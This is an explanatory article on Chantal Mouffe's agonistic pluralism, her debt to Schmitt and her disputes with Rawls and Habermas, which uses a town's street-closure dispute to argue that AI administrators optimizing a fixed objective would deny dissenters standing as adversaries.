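# Agonistic pluralism and the adversary–enemy distinction as objections to AI government

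## What agonistic pluralism is and what government by AI would mean

Agonistic pluralism is a theory of democracy, named after the Greek *agon*, a contest. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe set it out in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000). Mouffe thinks that some political conflicts can never be resolved rationally, and that democratic institutions should let the parties fight while leaving each a legitimate place. Many other theorists expect good procedures to reduce political conflict, through either bargaining between interests or discussion between reasonable people. She argued chiefly against the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that citizens could reason their way to a moral consensus. The theory also bears on a newer proposal, that AI systems should take over some or all of the work of government because they would do it better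 than people. It raises the question of what would happen to people who reject a ruling AI's objective, even if that objective were the best anyone had been able to give it.

The answer depends on what kind of conflict politics is, and on that subject Mouffe borrows from a thinker whose own politics she opposes.

### Schmitt's friend–enemy criterion

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German constitutional lawyer and a leading critic of liberalism in the Weimar Republic. In *The Concept of the Political* (first version 1927, English edition 2007), he looked for a way to distinguish political matters from all others. He reasoned that the final distinction in morality is between good and evil, in aesthetics between beautiful and ugly, and in economics between profitable and unprofitable. In politics, it is between friend and enemy. Schmitt said expressly that this was a criterion for recognising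 the political, not an exhaustive definition.

Schmitt used "enemy" in a narrow sense. The enemy is the Latin *hostis*, against whom a people fights, and not the *inimicus*, whom a private person hates. People need not think him wicked or ugly, and trading with him may even be profitable. He is the enemy because one body of people confronts another and there is a real possibility of combat between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, any distinction, whether of religion, language or culture, becomes political for Schmitt once it sorts people into groups willing to fight. The end of one quarrel is therefore no reason to expect politics to end, since people may divide over something else.

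Schmitt argued that neither a general norm fixed in advance nor a neutral third party can decide such a conflict, and that only the participants can judge whether the other side means to negate their way of life. An AI that applied one fixed objective impartially to everybody would be a neutral third party applying a general norm, so if Schmitt is right it could not settle the conflict, however well it calculated. Schmitt also observed that people denounce their opponents as "political" to present themselves as purely scientific, economic or moral, and therefore superior, and he considered this a political manoeuvre too.

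A weak point in the argument is that Schmitt treats the group as if it were a person under attack, who may judge for herself whether her life is in danger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, a political community can cease to exist while all its members live on. When a group names its enemy, it is therefore deciding who belongs to it as well as protecting an existence it already had. This is a bigger problem for Schmitt than for Mouffe, who holds that collective identities are always constructed and that people can therefore construct them differently.

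### What Mouffe takes from Schmitt and what she refuses

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. He defended Hitler's extra-judicial killings of political opponents and worked to purge German jurisprudence of Jewish influence. He lost his power in legal academia in 1936 after infighting with competitors. He never repented. Scholars still dispute whether his Weimar writings can be separated from his Nazism. Some read them as a sound analysis of what a liberal constitution presupposes, while others find in them the same ideas of law and sovereignty that led him to fascism.

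Mouffe still reads Schmitt because she thinks theorists who want a liberal democracy that can win its citizens' active support must face the arguments of those who attacked its foundations. In an interview, *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, she recalls that neither she nor Ernesto Laclau had read Schmitt when they wrote *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), the book that put antagonism at the centre of their theory. A friend pointed out the likeness afterwards. If her recollection is right, her claim that antagonism is permanent has other roots, and rejecting Schmitt does not refute it. Her debt to him may still go beyond a single distinction. *The Dissociative and Polemical Political* (2011) argues that his ideas about theory itself also inspired her.

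Mouffe takes from Schmitt the idea that politics always concerns a "we", which needs a "they" to distinguish itself from. Most of these divisions are harmless, but under some conditions any of them can become a division between friend and enemy, and no institution can abolish that possibility. She also adopts his complaint that liberals describe politics in terms borrowed from economics or ethics, and so treat an opponent as either a competitor in a market or a partner in a debate.

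Mouffe rejects Schmitt's conclusion about democracy. Schmitt started from the claim that democratic equality holds only among the members of a particular people, not among all human beings, so somebody must decide who belongs. He then argued that the members must share some substantive characteristic, because otherwise majority rule is only one faction ruling another. Where that sameness is missing, he concluded, a sovereign must create it, if necessary by suppressing or expelling the internal enemies who do not fit.

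Mouffe (1997), in *Carl Schmitt and the Paradox of Democracy*, accepts the start of this argument. She argues that a democracy needs a boundary because citizens of nowhere in particular have no laws to make and can at best appeal to a transnational court. But in a liberal democracy, people can always challenge the boundary by appealing to humanity and human rights. The democratic and liberal principles therefore conflict, and neither ever fully prevails. Schmitt thought this contradiction must destroy the regime, whereas Mouffe sees it as a tension that citizens benefit from repeatedly negotiating.

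In the later interview, Mouffe says that Schmitt and Habermas both believe antagonism and pluralist democracy cannot coexist. Because Schmitt accepted antagonism, he gave up on pluralist democracy, whereas Habermas defends it and so has to deny antagonism. Mouffe wants to keep both, which she can do only if antagonism can take more than one form.

### The vocabulary, applied to one street

Suppose a town is arguing about whether to close its main street to cars. The families and cyclists who live near the street want it closed. The shopkeepers want it open, and so do people from outlying villages that have no bus. Losing a dispute like this can do people serious harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Past Present and Future of Democracy* gives traffic infrastructure as an example of technology that helps many people but can still keep some in subordination, for instance if they cannot reach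 suitable workplaces.

Mouffe uses *the political* to mean the dimension of antagonism inherent in human relations. In the town, it is the ever-present possibility that residents will divide into an "us" to whom the place belongs and a "them" who are ruining it, and will come to treat each other as enemies. She uses *politics* to mean the practices, discourses and institutions that try to establish order under that possibility. In the town, these include the council, elections, public hearings and angry letters to the local paper, none of which removes the possibility of antagonism.

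*Antagonism* is a struggle between *enemies*. The drivers and the cyclists are enemies when the drivers say that the cyclists are newcomers with no business deciding anything, the cyclists say that people who drive past a school deserve no hearing, and each camp tries to shut the other out of the decision. *Agonism* is a struggle between *adversaries*. Each camp still wants what it wanted before, and they are no closer to agreement, but each accepts that the other may campaign, win the next election and undo the result. Mouffe defines an adversary as somebody whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we do not question.

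Mouffe distinguishes the adversary from the liberal competitor. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality for all but disagree about what those words require. One camp thinks of a child's freedom to cross the road, the other of the villagers' equal claim to the centre of their own town. She calls this combination of shared allegiance and lasting disagreement a *conflictual consensus* and denies that further discussion would turn it into a full one. The town may compromise, say by closing the street at weekends. She accepts such compromises as part of politics but regards them as temporary respites in a continuing confrontation.

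An adversary is still a kind of enemy, but a legitimate one. Critics have asked whether this idea is stable. Roskamm, who writes on planning theory, argues that taming antagonism into agonism is neither possible nor necessary. Mouffe also keeps the category of plain enemy. In a later restatement, *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she applies it to people who reject the conflictual consensus itself and so cannot take part in the agonistic struggle. In the town, a group that wanted to take the vote away from the villagers would be an enemy in this sense.

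Other political theorists also call themselves agonists. *Agonism and Institutionalism* (2018), following Mark Wenman, includes among their shared views a radical pluralism that treats the diversity of values as a condition of political life rather than a problem to solve. William Connolly, who draws on Nietzsche, asks citizens for "agonistic respect", a readiness to admit that others can contest even their deepest commitments. Bonnie Honig, who draws on both Nietzsche and Hannah Arendt, argues that every settlement leaves remainders, meaning people and claims it cannot do justice to, and that contest must stay open for their sake. James Tully works on struggles for recognition, such as those of Indigenous peoples, and treats the rules of recognition as permanently open to renegotiation. Mouffe thinks Connolly and Honig leave room for a politics that would, under certain conditions, coincide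 completely with ethics, and she does not share their optimism. Her version therefore conflicts most directly with the idea of a perfectly ethical administrator.

### Objective functions and three degrees of AI government

An *objective function* is a rule that scores outcomes so that an optimizing system can rank them. If X is the set of available decisions, the function U assigns a number U(x) to each decision x in X, and the system picks the decision with the highest number. When the consequences are uncertain, it picks the decision with the highest expected score.

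For the street, a simple objective would be

U = −(T + wI)

where T is the number of hours that people spend travelling in a year, I is the number of people injured in traffic, and w is the number of hours that count as much as one injury. Suppose that closing the street adds 10,000 hours of travel a year and prevents two injuries. Closing then scores higher whenever 2w is greater than 10,000, that is, whenever w is above 5,000. With w at 4,000 the street stays open, and with w at 6,000 it closes. Better traffic data would improve the estimates of the hours and the injuries. It would not supply w. Engineers could write a value down, or they could have the system infer one from people's past choices, but then somebody has to say whose choices count and how much. The formula also leaves things out. Nothing in it registers whether the villagers still feel that the town is theirs.

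How much this matters depends on what the system is allowed to do with its scores. If it is an *adviser*, the council still votes and may ignore the calculation, and the villagers may challenge it at the hearing as they would any other argument.

As an *administrator of delegated decisions*, the system regulates traffic itself, within limits, and its orders take legal effect immediately. The council still chooses w and can take the power back. An opponent of the closure may have nobody to persuade about this street, but she can campaign for a different w or for an end to the delegation.

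As a *ruler*, the system makes binding decisions in every area of government, and no human body can change its objective or dismiss it. Elections might continue, but the winners could not change anything the system had decided. Some people propose to bring this about through a *handover*, a deliberate transfer of governing control from humans to AI systems thought to be aligned with human interests.

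The term *AI administrator* covers both the delegate and the ruler, since each makes binding public decisions by optimizing an objective. The objection drawn from Mouffe applies mainly to the ruler. It applies to the delegate to the extent that citizens can no longer change the objective, either because the law forbids it or because everyone regards the value of w as a technical matter. When an administrator presents its objective as what reason requires, it treats the people who would have chosen 4,000 as mistaken, rather than as a party that lost and may win next time. They have no office to compete for and no recognised standing as opponents, and Mouffe's theory predicts that their conflict will return in a more hostile form. An adviser mostly escapes the objection, but a council that adopts every recommendation and answers complaints by citing the system's neutrality has in effect delegated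 its power.

People answer the objection in three ways. Some hold that AI would govern so much better than people do that the loss of political contest would be worth it. Others think AI can help citizens find agreement they really endorse, which Mouffe believes they cannot ultimately reach. Still others accept much of what she says and want to design automated government so that people can contest its decisions, its models and its objective. Those who raise the objection and those who answer it disagree about four questions: whether material abundance would end political conflict, whether care for people's welfare can stand in for the groups they identify with, whether conflict becomes more hostile when it loses its legitimate outlet, and whether a single AI administrator for the whole world would be better or worse than several powers.

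## Why Mouffe holds that no rational consensus is final

Suppose somebody could give the losers of a political dispute reasons that they were bound to accept for thinking the decision right. A government that always decided correctly would then owe them an explanation and not much else. Mouffe denies that such reasons exist for the questions that divide people most deeply. She makes the case in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), a book of essays, and in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, published the same year. She does not number her steps, but the argument has four:

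1. Democracy needs a bounded people, while liberalism appeals to all humanity. Citizens can negotiate the tension between these principles but never resolve it.
2. Every "we" depends on something that it excludes, its *constitutive outside*.
3. People can agree on procedures only if they already share a form of life, which reasons alone cannot give them.
4. Every consensus therefore excludes something and is the provisional result of power.

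### The democratic paradox

Before a town can vote on its main street, somebody has to decide whether people from the outlying villages can vote. The vote can't settle this, since its result depends on who takes part. Mouffe thinks that forming any "people" requires such a moment of closure, and that liberals have trouble admitting this because they speak of human beings in general.

Liberal rights let outsiders challenge the boundary, and they also restrict what the people inside it may decide. The website Democracy Paradox (2021) quotes Mouffe's remark that the legitimacy of limiting popular sovereignty in the name of liberty cannot be contested in a liberal democracy. The site objects that this is a tension and not a paradox, and that liberalism also supplies freedoms that democracy needs, such as speech and assembly.

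Habermas goes further and calls individual rights and popular sovereignty "co-original", because self-government protects the rights and the rights make self-government possible. Rawls also hopes to reconcile the tradition of Locke, which gives priority to freedom of conscience, property and the rule of law, with that of Rousseau, which gives priority to equal political liberties and public life. Mouffe agrees that liberal democracy needs both individual rights and self-government, but thinks each philosopher ends up ranking one above the other. Habermas complains that Rawls values political participation as a means of authorising private freedom, while the philosopher Charles Larmore observes that Habermas values individual rights because they make self-government possible.

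Mouffe has shown so far that liberal democracies keep having to renegotiate the balance. To show that they will always have to, she needs a more general claim about what it takes to form a group, because two failed reconciliations do not prove that a third must fail.

### The constitutive outside

The phrase comes from Henry Staten's *Wittgenstein and Derrida* (1984), a reading of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. In *Deconstructing radical democracy* (2004), the geographer Barnett explains how Mouffe and Laclau use it: an identity exists only in relation to something different from it, and that difference both confirms and threatens the identity.

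Laclau and Mouffe had worked out the underlying argument in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, drawing partly on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. The political theorist Norval reconstructs the argument in *Frontiers in Question*. Suppose we try to define a group by listing its members' characteristics. We could extend the list almost without end and would have no reason to stop at any point, so the group needs a limit. If what lay beyond that limit were just another difference, like that between the town's bakers and its butchers, it would belong to the same system and could not bound it. Laclau and Mouffe conclude that what lies beyond must be something the group rejects, and that the members become equivalent to one another by opposing it. A florist, a delivery driver and a retired villager may have little in common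 until they all oppose the plan to close the street.

The outside also prevents the group from ever being complete. Laclau and Mouffe give the example of a landowner who expels a peasant from the land. The two are antagonists because the landowner stops the peasant from being a peasant.

If this is right, a consensus that included everybody could not form a "we", because it would have no limit. The limit that makes a political community possible also prevents it from being fully realised. The philosopher Tanesini (*In search of community*) thinks Mouffe's whole model rests on this paradox, including her advice to treat opponents as adversaries instead of trying to resolve the conflict with them.

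### Mouffe's use of Wittgenstein

Mouffe separately argues that good procedures cannot produce a purely rational agreement. She takes this argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though she does not claim to find a political theory there.

People have to apply the rules that make up a procedure. Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost, which does not itself settle whether the traveller should follow the finger or go the opposite way. Suppose the council rules that everyone affected by the closure may speak at the hearing. Somebody has to decide whether that includes a man who drives through twice a year. The council could define "affected" as using the street every week, but then somebody has to decide what counts as using it. People usually stop asking such questions because they have learned to apply words in similar ways and find the same applications obvious. Wittgenstein calls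 this background of shared practice a *form of life*, and says communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions.

In *Wittgenstein, Political Theory and Democracy*, Mouffe concludes that procedures always involve ethical commitments and that none is neutral. She also denies that there is a single most rational way of following democratic rules. When two people do not share enough background, they run out of reasons to offer each other, and in Wittgenstein's words, "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". She therefore thinks citizens become loyal to democracy by taking part in practices that lead them to identify with democratic values, not through proof that democracy is rational.

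The argument concerns the source of agreement and leaves open how far agreement could spread. The American philosopher Richard Rorty accepts that no neutral premises lead to democracy, yet he thinks that economic growth and the right "sentimental education" could build a universal consensus around liberal institutions. Mouffe objects that Rorty never questions the superiority of the liberal way of life. That may be fair, but it does not show that his consensus is impossible. Such a consensus would not be a product of reason, but it might still exclude nobody. Mouffe therefore has to rely on the constitutive outside to support her claim that every consensus involves exclusion.

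Taking the two arguments together, Mouffe describes every consensus as the temporary result of a provisional *hegemony*, a contingent order in which one group's view has come to count as the general interest. She argues that a power able to impose itself must have seemed legitimate to some people, and that legitimacy always depends on some power having succeeded, because it has no foundation prior to politics. She does not mean that all power is legitimate. Ending a deliberation means deciding against other possibilities, so she holds that whoever ends it should take responsibility for that decision and not hide behind general rules.

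### Rawls's reasonable persons

Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position", where they must set aside their own circumstances and interests. He accepts that free citizens will always disagree about religion, morality and philosophy, but hopes they can still reach an "overlapping consensus" on a conception of justice for their common institutions. He considers political power legitimate when it is exercised in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse.

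Joshua Cohen, a follower of Rawls, calls people "reasonable" if they defend institutions with considerations that others, as free and equal persons, have reason to accept. Somebody who refuses to argue on those terms does not count against the consensus. According to *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project* (Jones 2014), Rawls and Habermas both blame a failure to agree on participants who have not put their claims in universalizable terms. This makes the theory hard to test, since any persistent dissenter may count as unreasonable.

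Mouffe accepts some limits herself, since she also excludes people who reject liberty and equality altogether, but she objects when theorists present a political limit as a requirement of morality or reason. Someone shut out by a political decision can campaign to reverse it, whereas someone judged unreasonable must first prove that she is fit to take part.

Rawls says that people who express resentment must be prepared to show why institutions are unjust or how others have injured them. The philosopher Stanley Cavell, whom Mouffe follows here, worries about people who cannot do this. He takes Rawls to imply that the rest of us may then consider our conduct above reproach and end the conversation. Cavell's counterexample is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The moral consensus around her has deprived her of a voice, so her failure to state a case is part of the injustice and not evidence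 against it.

Ebeling (2014), in *Wenn der Spaten sich zurückbiegt*, offers a more conciliatory reading, suggesting that Rawls and Mouffe study different kinds of disagreement. Rawls is mainly concerned with people who share a democratic form of life and can still persuade one another with reasons, and Mouffe with radical disagreement, where reasons no longer persuade the other side. This seems right about much of the dispute, but it leaves open who decides that a given opponent has moved from one kind of disagreement to the other. Ebeling ends by asking where democratic forms of life stop, and Mouffe holds that any answer to that question will be political.

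### Habermas's ideal speech situation

Habermas appears better placed to answer the complaint about exclusion, because he does not fix the agenda or the participants in advance. In his ideal speech situation, everyone has the same chance to speak, to question the topic and to challenge the rules of the discussion. Anyone left out can demand entry by showing that the proposed norm affects them. The closer a real discussion comes to these conditions, the more likely it is that what everyone accepts is in everyone's interest. Habermas treats the ideal as a guide and does not expect it to be fully reached, because of empirical obstacles, chiefly people's inability to set aside all their particular interests.

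Mouffe replies that the obstacles are ontological, meaning that they are part of what communication is. People understand one another through particular languages, habits and attachments. If we removed these to make the discussion impartial, there would be no discussion left. She borrows Wittgenstein's image of walking on ice, where the lack of friction makes conditions ideal in one sense but also makes walking impossible.

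Mouffe also draws on the criticisms Habermas and Rawls make of each other. Habermas says Rawls cannot avoid disputed questions about truth and rationality, because Rawls's notions of the "reasonable" and of the person depend on them. Rawls says Habermas's approach cannot be purely procedural, because nobody can design a procedure without some view about its results. She thinks both criticisms are correct, and that no area of politics is protected from pluralism.

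The image of the ice supports a weaker conclusion than Mouffe wants. Every discussion needs some shared form of life, but it does not follow that the participants' forms of life must conflict, or that they have too little in common to settle the matter. Habermas builds on this point, as *“Pasiones”, identidades colectivas y deliberación* (Engelken-Jorge, 2010) explains. He thinks that people who have lost a common morality still share the practice of communicating, in which they commit themselves to defending their assertions with reasons. Engelken-Jorge also accuses Mouffe of having too strict an idea of reason. She expects each step of an argument to follow deductively from the last, while Habermas has ordinary informal argument in mind. If only deduction counted as rational, nearly all political persuasion would look like an exercise of power.

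Habermas can also admit that everyday deliberation rarely ends in consensus. On Engelken-Jorge's account, Habermas then relies on solidarity between citizens to make a decision acceptable to those it burdens most. Mouffe rejects consensus even as an aim because, as Tanesini explains, people who believe they are approaching full agreement are liable to overlook the groups they have silenced. This is a serious warning about how people behave, but it does not prove that the aim is incoherent.

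### Does a "we" need a "they"?

Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other*, argues against the claim that every group needs an outside. He considers two arguments that seem to support it. The first, from Hegel, is that I can see myself as a self only if someone I recognise as a self also recognises me. The second, from Charles Taylor, is that my sense of who I am can develop only through dialogue. Abizadeh thinks that applying these arguments to groups commits a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Each person may need other people, but those people can belong to her own group. If all human beings recognised and talked to one another, they would meet both requirements with nobody left outside.

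Abizadeh says that Mouffe confuses difference, in Derrida's sense, with alterity. Even if a word or an identity has meaning only by contrast, the contrast need not be with another group. Tanesini similarly argues that a boundary requires only that we can make sense of something lying beyond it. For instance, a "we" of all humanity could define itself against its own violent past. Abizadeh allows that a global identity may face many obstacles, but denies that it is metaphysically impossible or conceptually confused.

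Mouffe's best reply is to give up the external group and point to divisions inside the community. World citizens would still have to decide what liberty and equality required, say about inheritance or land ownership, and every decision would adopt one interpretation and reject others. The outside would then consist of rejected positions, whose supporters would be fellow citizens. Every consensus would still exclude some position, but it would no longer follow that every consensus excludes a person, because a position could remain excluded after its last supporters had freely changed their minds.

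Norval makes a different point, that a contrast is also much less than an enemy. She notes that we can use the word "game" without defining it or opposing games to anything. Wittgenstein held that games are connected by overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family, and Linda Nicholson has proposed understanding the word "woman" in the same way. So we can reject fixed essences, as Mouffe does, without concluding that opposition creates identities. Wittgenstein's counterexample is awkward for Mouffe because she relies on him against Habermas. Norval finds no special emphasis on opposition in Saussure and traces that emphasis to Schmitt and to Georges Sorel, the French theorist of the general strike. Although she had used the idea of a constitutive outside in her own work, she recommends that political analysts abandon it.

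Mouffe can reply that she has only ever claimed that any "they" can become an enemy under some conditions, not that every "they" is one. This claim is much more plausible, but the logic of identity no longer supports it, so she needs evidence from history and psychology about how easily ordinary divisions turn hostile. Barnett complains that Mouffe and Laclau build hostility into the definition of the political, and so neglect other ways of relating to people unlike ourselves, such as generosity and hospitality. Engelken-Jorge thinks Mouffe's critique assumes a pessimistic view of human beings, and that Habermas has better grounds for his own view.

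Tanesini doubts that saying "we" always draws a boundary. "She is just like us" can be condescending, since it makes us the standard, but "We are just like her" can mean that we share her reactions and that she is entitled to make claims on us. Tanesini's example comes from the film *Torch Song Trilogy*, in which Arnold says the Jewish prayer for the dead at his lover's grave. Arnold's mother, who has come to mourn her husband, demands to know what he is doing. He answers that he is doing exactly what she is doing, and she accuses him of blasphemy. Arnold is asking her to see that the prayer extends to his grief too. If she did, they would be a community again, and nobody would have to leave it. Tanesini accepts that such appeals often fail and can always fail, but she objects that Mouffe treats their failure as necessary.

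A defender of Mouffe could answer that acknowledging people's claims does not decide between them. Even if the villagers and the cyclists fully acknowledge one another, the street will still be either open or closed. A political "we" has to act, and as long as the claims conflict, its decision will go against somebody's claim. Here too, the exclusion comes from having to choose and not from the grammar of "we".

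### Whether the claim undermines itself

Mouffe's claim that no political consensus is final can't be refuted just by applying it to itself. The claim is about political consensuses but isn't one, just as "every treaty can be broken" isn't a treaty. It could be true even if most people rejected it.

Ebeling has a better version of this objection. Mouffe denies that anybody can stand outside all forms of life and judge between them. But she also says that there may be several just political orders, each the product of its own context, and that we can still tell just regimes from unjust ones. If the word "just" has meaning only within a form of life, it is unclear what standpoint lets her call several orders just. Ebeling calls contextualism "flat" when its proponents take up the outside standpoint they deny to others. He reads Wittgenstein as saying that we judge from within our own form of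 life, by criteria that are perfectly clear to us but may not give reasons to somebody outside it. The existence of many forms of life would then be no argument against people who justify their institutions to those who share their form of life.

Mouffe can answer the charge of contradiction in two ways. First, she can say that people can use reason to find its limits, since proving that no argument could settle a question does not settle the question. This is consistent, but it commits her to a universal truth about politics, and she would need a sound proof of it. Second, she can rely on a footnote in which she calls agonistic pluralism a "redescription" of liberal democracy, a term she takes from Rorty. A redescription offers people a different way of understanding what they already do, and they may adopt it because it makes better sense of their experience. This avoids the contradiction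 because she would not be trying to prove anything. But then she could not also tell Habermas that his ideal is a conceptual impossibility, as she does in the same paper.

Mouffe treats the rule that liberal democracies may limit popular sovereignty as beyond contest, which raises a smaller version of the same problem. Her best defence is that the rule is conditional. A regime must accept it to be a liberal democracy, but the rule does not imply that reason requires everyone to want one.

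### Impossible in principle, or never known to be complete

Mouffe's argument can support either of two conclusions. The stronger one, which she asserts repeatedly, is that a rational consensus excluding nobody is impossible in principle. The objections leave this unproved, because although every decision rejects some option, there may not always be people who still want that option and have good reason to.

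The weak claim, which needs no theory of the constitutive outside, is that nobody can know that a consensus is complete. People will have to apply any rule to cases its drafters did not foresee, and may then find that they had never agreed. Somebody in Nora's position may be unable to state her complaint in terms that others recognise. Anyone who announces that all reasonable people agree has already decided who is reasonable. Tanesini rejects the paradox but still accepts that we can never rule out that our ideal of community is helping to oppress somebody.

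The objection to AI government needs only the weak claim. Suppose an AI administrator consults everybody in the town, sets the value of an injury at 6,000 hours of travel and finds no remaining dissent. If the strong claim is true, it must have suppressed or missed somebody, whereas under the weak claim it may be right. It still cannot treat the absence of recorded dissent as proof that no legitimate opponent exists, so people should keep a way to reopen the question. The weak claim is therefore enough to reject a ruler that presents its objective as simply rational and gives its opponents no standing. It also lets us judge AI methods for finding agreement by their results, while the strong claim would rule out complete success in advance.

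The weaker premise leaves more room for a reply. People often make irreversible decisions without being certain, and a defender of AI rule could say that a very capable system would detect hidden complaints better than any election. If so, its conclusions might deserve great confidence, but the villagers could not check them independently. If officials tell a villager that the system has already counted her objection, including the part she cannot yet put into words, she must trust them unless she can contest the result.

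## Turning enemies into adversaries

An appeals procedure lets a villager reopen the decision about the street, but she may still think that the people who made it have no right to run her town. The procedure does not make her and the cyclists adversaries, because that requires each camp to accept the other as a legitimate contender. Mouffe thinks the main task of democratic politics is to bring this acceptance about.

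### What changes and what stays the same

When the drivers and the cyclists stop being enemies and become adversaries, each side sees the other's part in the fight differently, though neither has persuaded the other of anything. The cyclists, for instance, stop trying to hold the hearing while the villagers are at work, and both camps accept the procedure that will decide who wins. Mouffe writes in *Democratic Politics and Conflict* that one side still has to lose, because nobody can rationally reconcile opposing projects of this kind.

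Mouffe describes the antagonism as "sublimated", a Freudian term for redirecting an impulse into an acceptable activity without getting rid of it. The antagonism can therefore always return if people who had regarded another group as merely different start to see it as a threat to their identity or existence.

Mouffe says in *The affects of democracy* that the conflictual consensus covers the values of liberty and equality and the institutions that embody them, and both camps have to accept them both. Each camp also has to recognise the other's demand as an interpretation of those values, even if it thinks the interpretation is a bad one. The camps may even disagree about whom "all" refers to in "liberty and equality for all", which Mouffe lists among the questions adversaries will go on disputing.

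These obligations are harder on some people than on others. If the villagers make up a fifth of the electorate and lose every vote, they must still be as loyal to the procedure as people who usually win. Mouffe relies here on the liberal half of liberal democracy. She said in an interview with Oppelt (2014), *Thinking the World Politically*, that she had been much more hostile to liberalism before she read Schmitt, and that studying him taught her to value what liberals had added to democracy, above all respect for minorities. Rights would protect the villagers from the majority, but the villagers would also need allies to have any chance of winning.

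### Competitors and enemies

Many liberals also call political opponents adversaries, but Mouffe thinks they are describing competitors. Competitors try to take office from one another on what they assume is neutral ground, and whoever wins leaves the underlying power relations unchanged. Two candidates for mayor are competitors if they both want the street open to cars and argue about who would run the car park better. A candidate who wants to ban cars from the whole centre is an adversary, because her victory would change whose needs the town treats as normal.

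On Mouffe's reading, enemies in Schmitt's sense cannot recognize each other's demands as legitimate, and pluralism between them would lead to civil war. Adversaries may fight over something just as serious, but they do so within limits that both sides accept.

Mouffe (2001), in *Why the left needs a political adversary not a moral enemy*, also describes an opponent whom people condemn as evil and refuse to talk to. This moral enemy is in one respect worse off than Schmitt's enemy, who need not be evil and with whom people might still do business.

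### The conditions for agonism

Mouffe thinks turning enemies into adversaries takes more than goodwill. People also need a choice between real alternatives, so the government and the opposition must offer clearly different policies. She calls this the "splitting of the summit", a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. According to *Can agonism be institutionalised?* (Lowndes and Paxton, 2018), she thought that Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin, the main centre-right and centre-left candidates for the French presidency, differed about as much as Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

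The alternatives must also give people a group to belong to. Mouffe thinks citizens act politically as part of a "we", out of passion as well as interest. She wants parties to form these collective identities around distinct democratic positions. If parties don't do this, she expects people to look for a "we" elsewhere.

Finally, dissenters need institutions through which they can win, so Mouffe defends parties and parliaments against activists who would do without them. The Indignados, who occupied Spanish squares in 2011, complained that they had a vote but no voice. Mouffe agrees, but she criticises them for refusing to vote in their own assemblies on the grounds that voting would divide them. She thinks they were hoping for a "we" that included everybody, and that no movement can transform a society without eventually gaining power in state institutions.

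Mouffe does not say how far apart the alternatives should be. If they are too close, voters have no real choice. If they are very far apart, the losing camp may lose so much that it would rather break the rules than accept defeat. Her conditions are therefore in tension, and a shared commitment to liberty and equality has to keep them compatible.

### The displacement claim

*On the Political* (2005) centres on Mouffe's prediction about what happens when these conditions fail. The book criticises Tony Blair's Third Way and the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck, who believed that the struggle between left and right had become obsolete. Beck expected antagonism to fade because modern people doubt everything, including whether they possess the truth, and so have less reason to make enemies. Mouffe thinks people will keep dividing into "us" and "them" however sceptical they become.

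She claims that when citizens cannot pursue a political disagreement by choosing between real alternatives, the disagreement persists, and they become more likely to express it through moral, religious, ethnic or national identities. These conflicts are more hostile because the parties have less to negotiate about. Drivers and cyclists can compromise by dividing the week between them, but people who believe that the other side is evil, or does not belong in the town, cannot compromise in this way.

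People on either side of the consensus can start this change. Those who feel excluded may turn to right-wing populist parties, which Mouffe says are often the only ones to promise that things could be different. These parties define "the people" against immigrants. Supporters of the consensus may do something similar. In her 2001 essay, Mouffe discusses Austria, where the conservatives had formed a coalition with the far-right Freedom Party the year before. She argues that centrist democrats still needed a "they" to unite against but, having declared adversarial politics over, could describe it only in moral terms, as an evil for all good democrats to condemn.

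Mouffe presents this as a danger, not an inevitable result. She also expects that too much consensus will make some people apathetic, and she considers protest movements such as the Indignados a much better response to the same frustration. Her claim is hard to test if apathy, protest and extremism all count as evidence for it.

An AI administrator could create the same conditions even if the parties had not converged, because no party could change the AI's objective. The villagers might then stop arguing about travel times and injuries and conclude that the system belonged to the city people.

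### Who remains an enemy

Some people remain enemies even when all the conditions hold. Mouffe says that every democracy must face the question of where pluralism stops, and she criticises Connolly for leaving the limits of agonistic respect unclear. For her, enemies are those who reject liberty and equality for all. Lowndes and Paxton, in their account of her view, add those who threaten the democratic process. Mouffe does not think enemies should ever be excluded permanently.

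Somebody has to apply this test, and adversaries disagree about what liberty and equality mean. Suppose a party says equality is for citizens and recent immigrants should therefore lose their housing benefits. Its supporters will say the party is interpreting the word "all", and its opponents will say the party is rejecting it. Mouffe gives no rule for telling a harsh interpretation from a rejection. In practice she is lenient towards voters. She thinks many supporters of right-wing populists are making a democratic demand to be heard, and she advises the left not to call them fascists, although she finds the exclusion of immigrants unacceptable.

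The danger is that a government will draw the line wherever it is convenient. Mouffe can ask only that whoever draws it take responsibility for it as a political decision and let others challenge it. But the people it excludes have lost their standing as participants, so they depend on others to challenge it for them, and Mouffe has no full answer to this. A regime should at least keep the decision out of the sole control of those who would gain from the exclusion.

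The test may also admit too many people. A campaigner could embrace liberty and equality but deny that a car has ever hurt anybody on the street, despite hospital records showing otherwise. He would still be an adversary by Mouffe's criterion. Excluding him would keep a falsehood out of the town's debate, but it would also set a dangerous precedent for an administrator with better data than everybody else. Its officials could then treat a disagreement about how much an injury matters as a factual mistake about traffic.

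### Whether adversaries need shared reasons

Several deliberative democrats argue that people cannot recognise one another as adversaries without the kind of reasoning Mouffe plays down. Eva Erman argues in *What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?* (2009) that two people cannot be in conflict unless they share some understanding of what is at stake. Mouffe says that adversaries share a "common symbolic space" and enemies do not, but if Erman is right, enemies must share one too, and it becomes unclear what changes when they turn into adversaries. Erman also thinks people reach this shared understanding through deliberation, by making claims whose reasons others can assess. On her view, nobody can know in advance that a conflict is irreconcilable.

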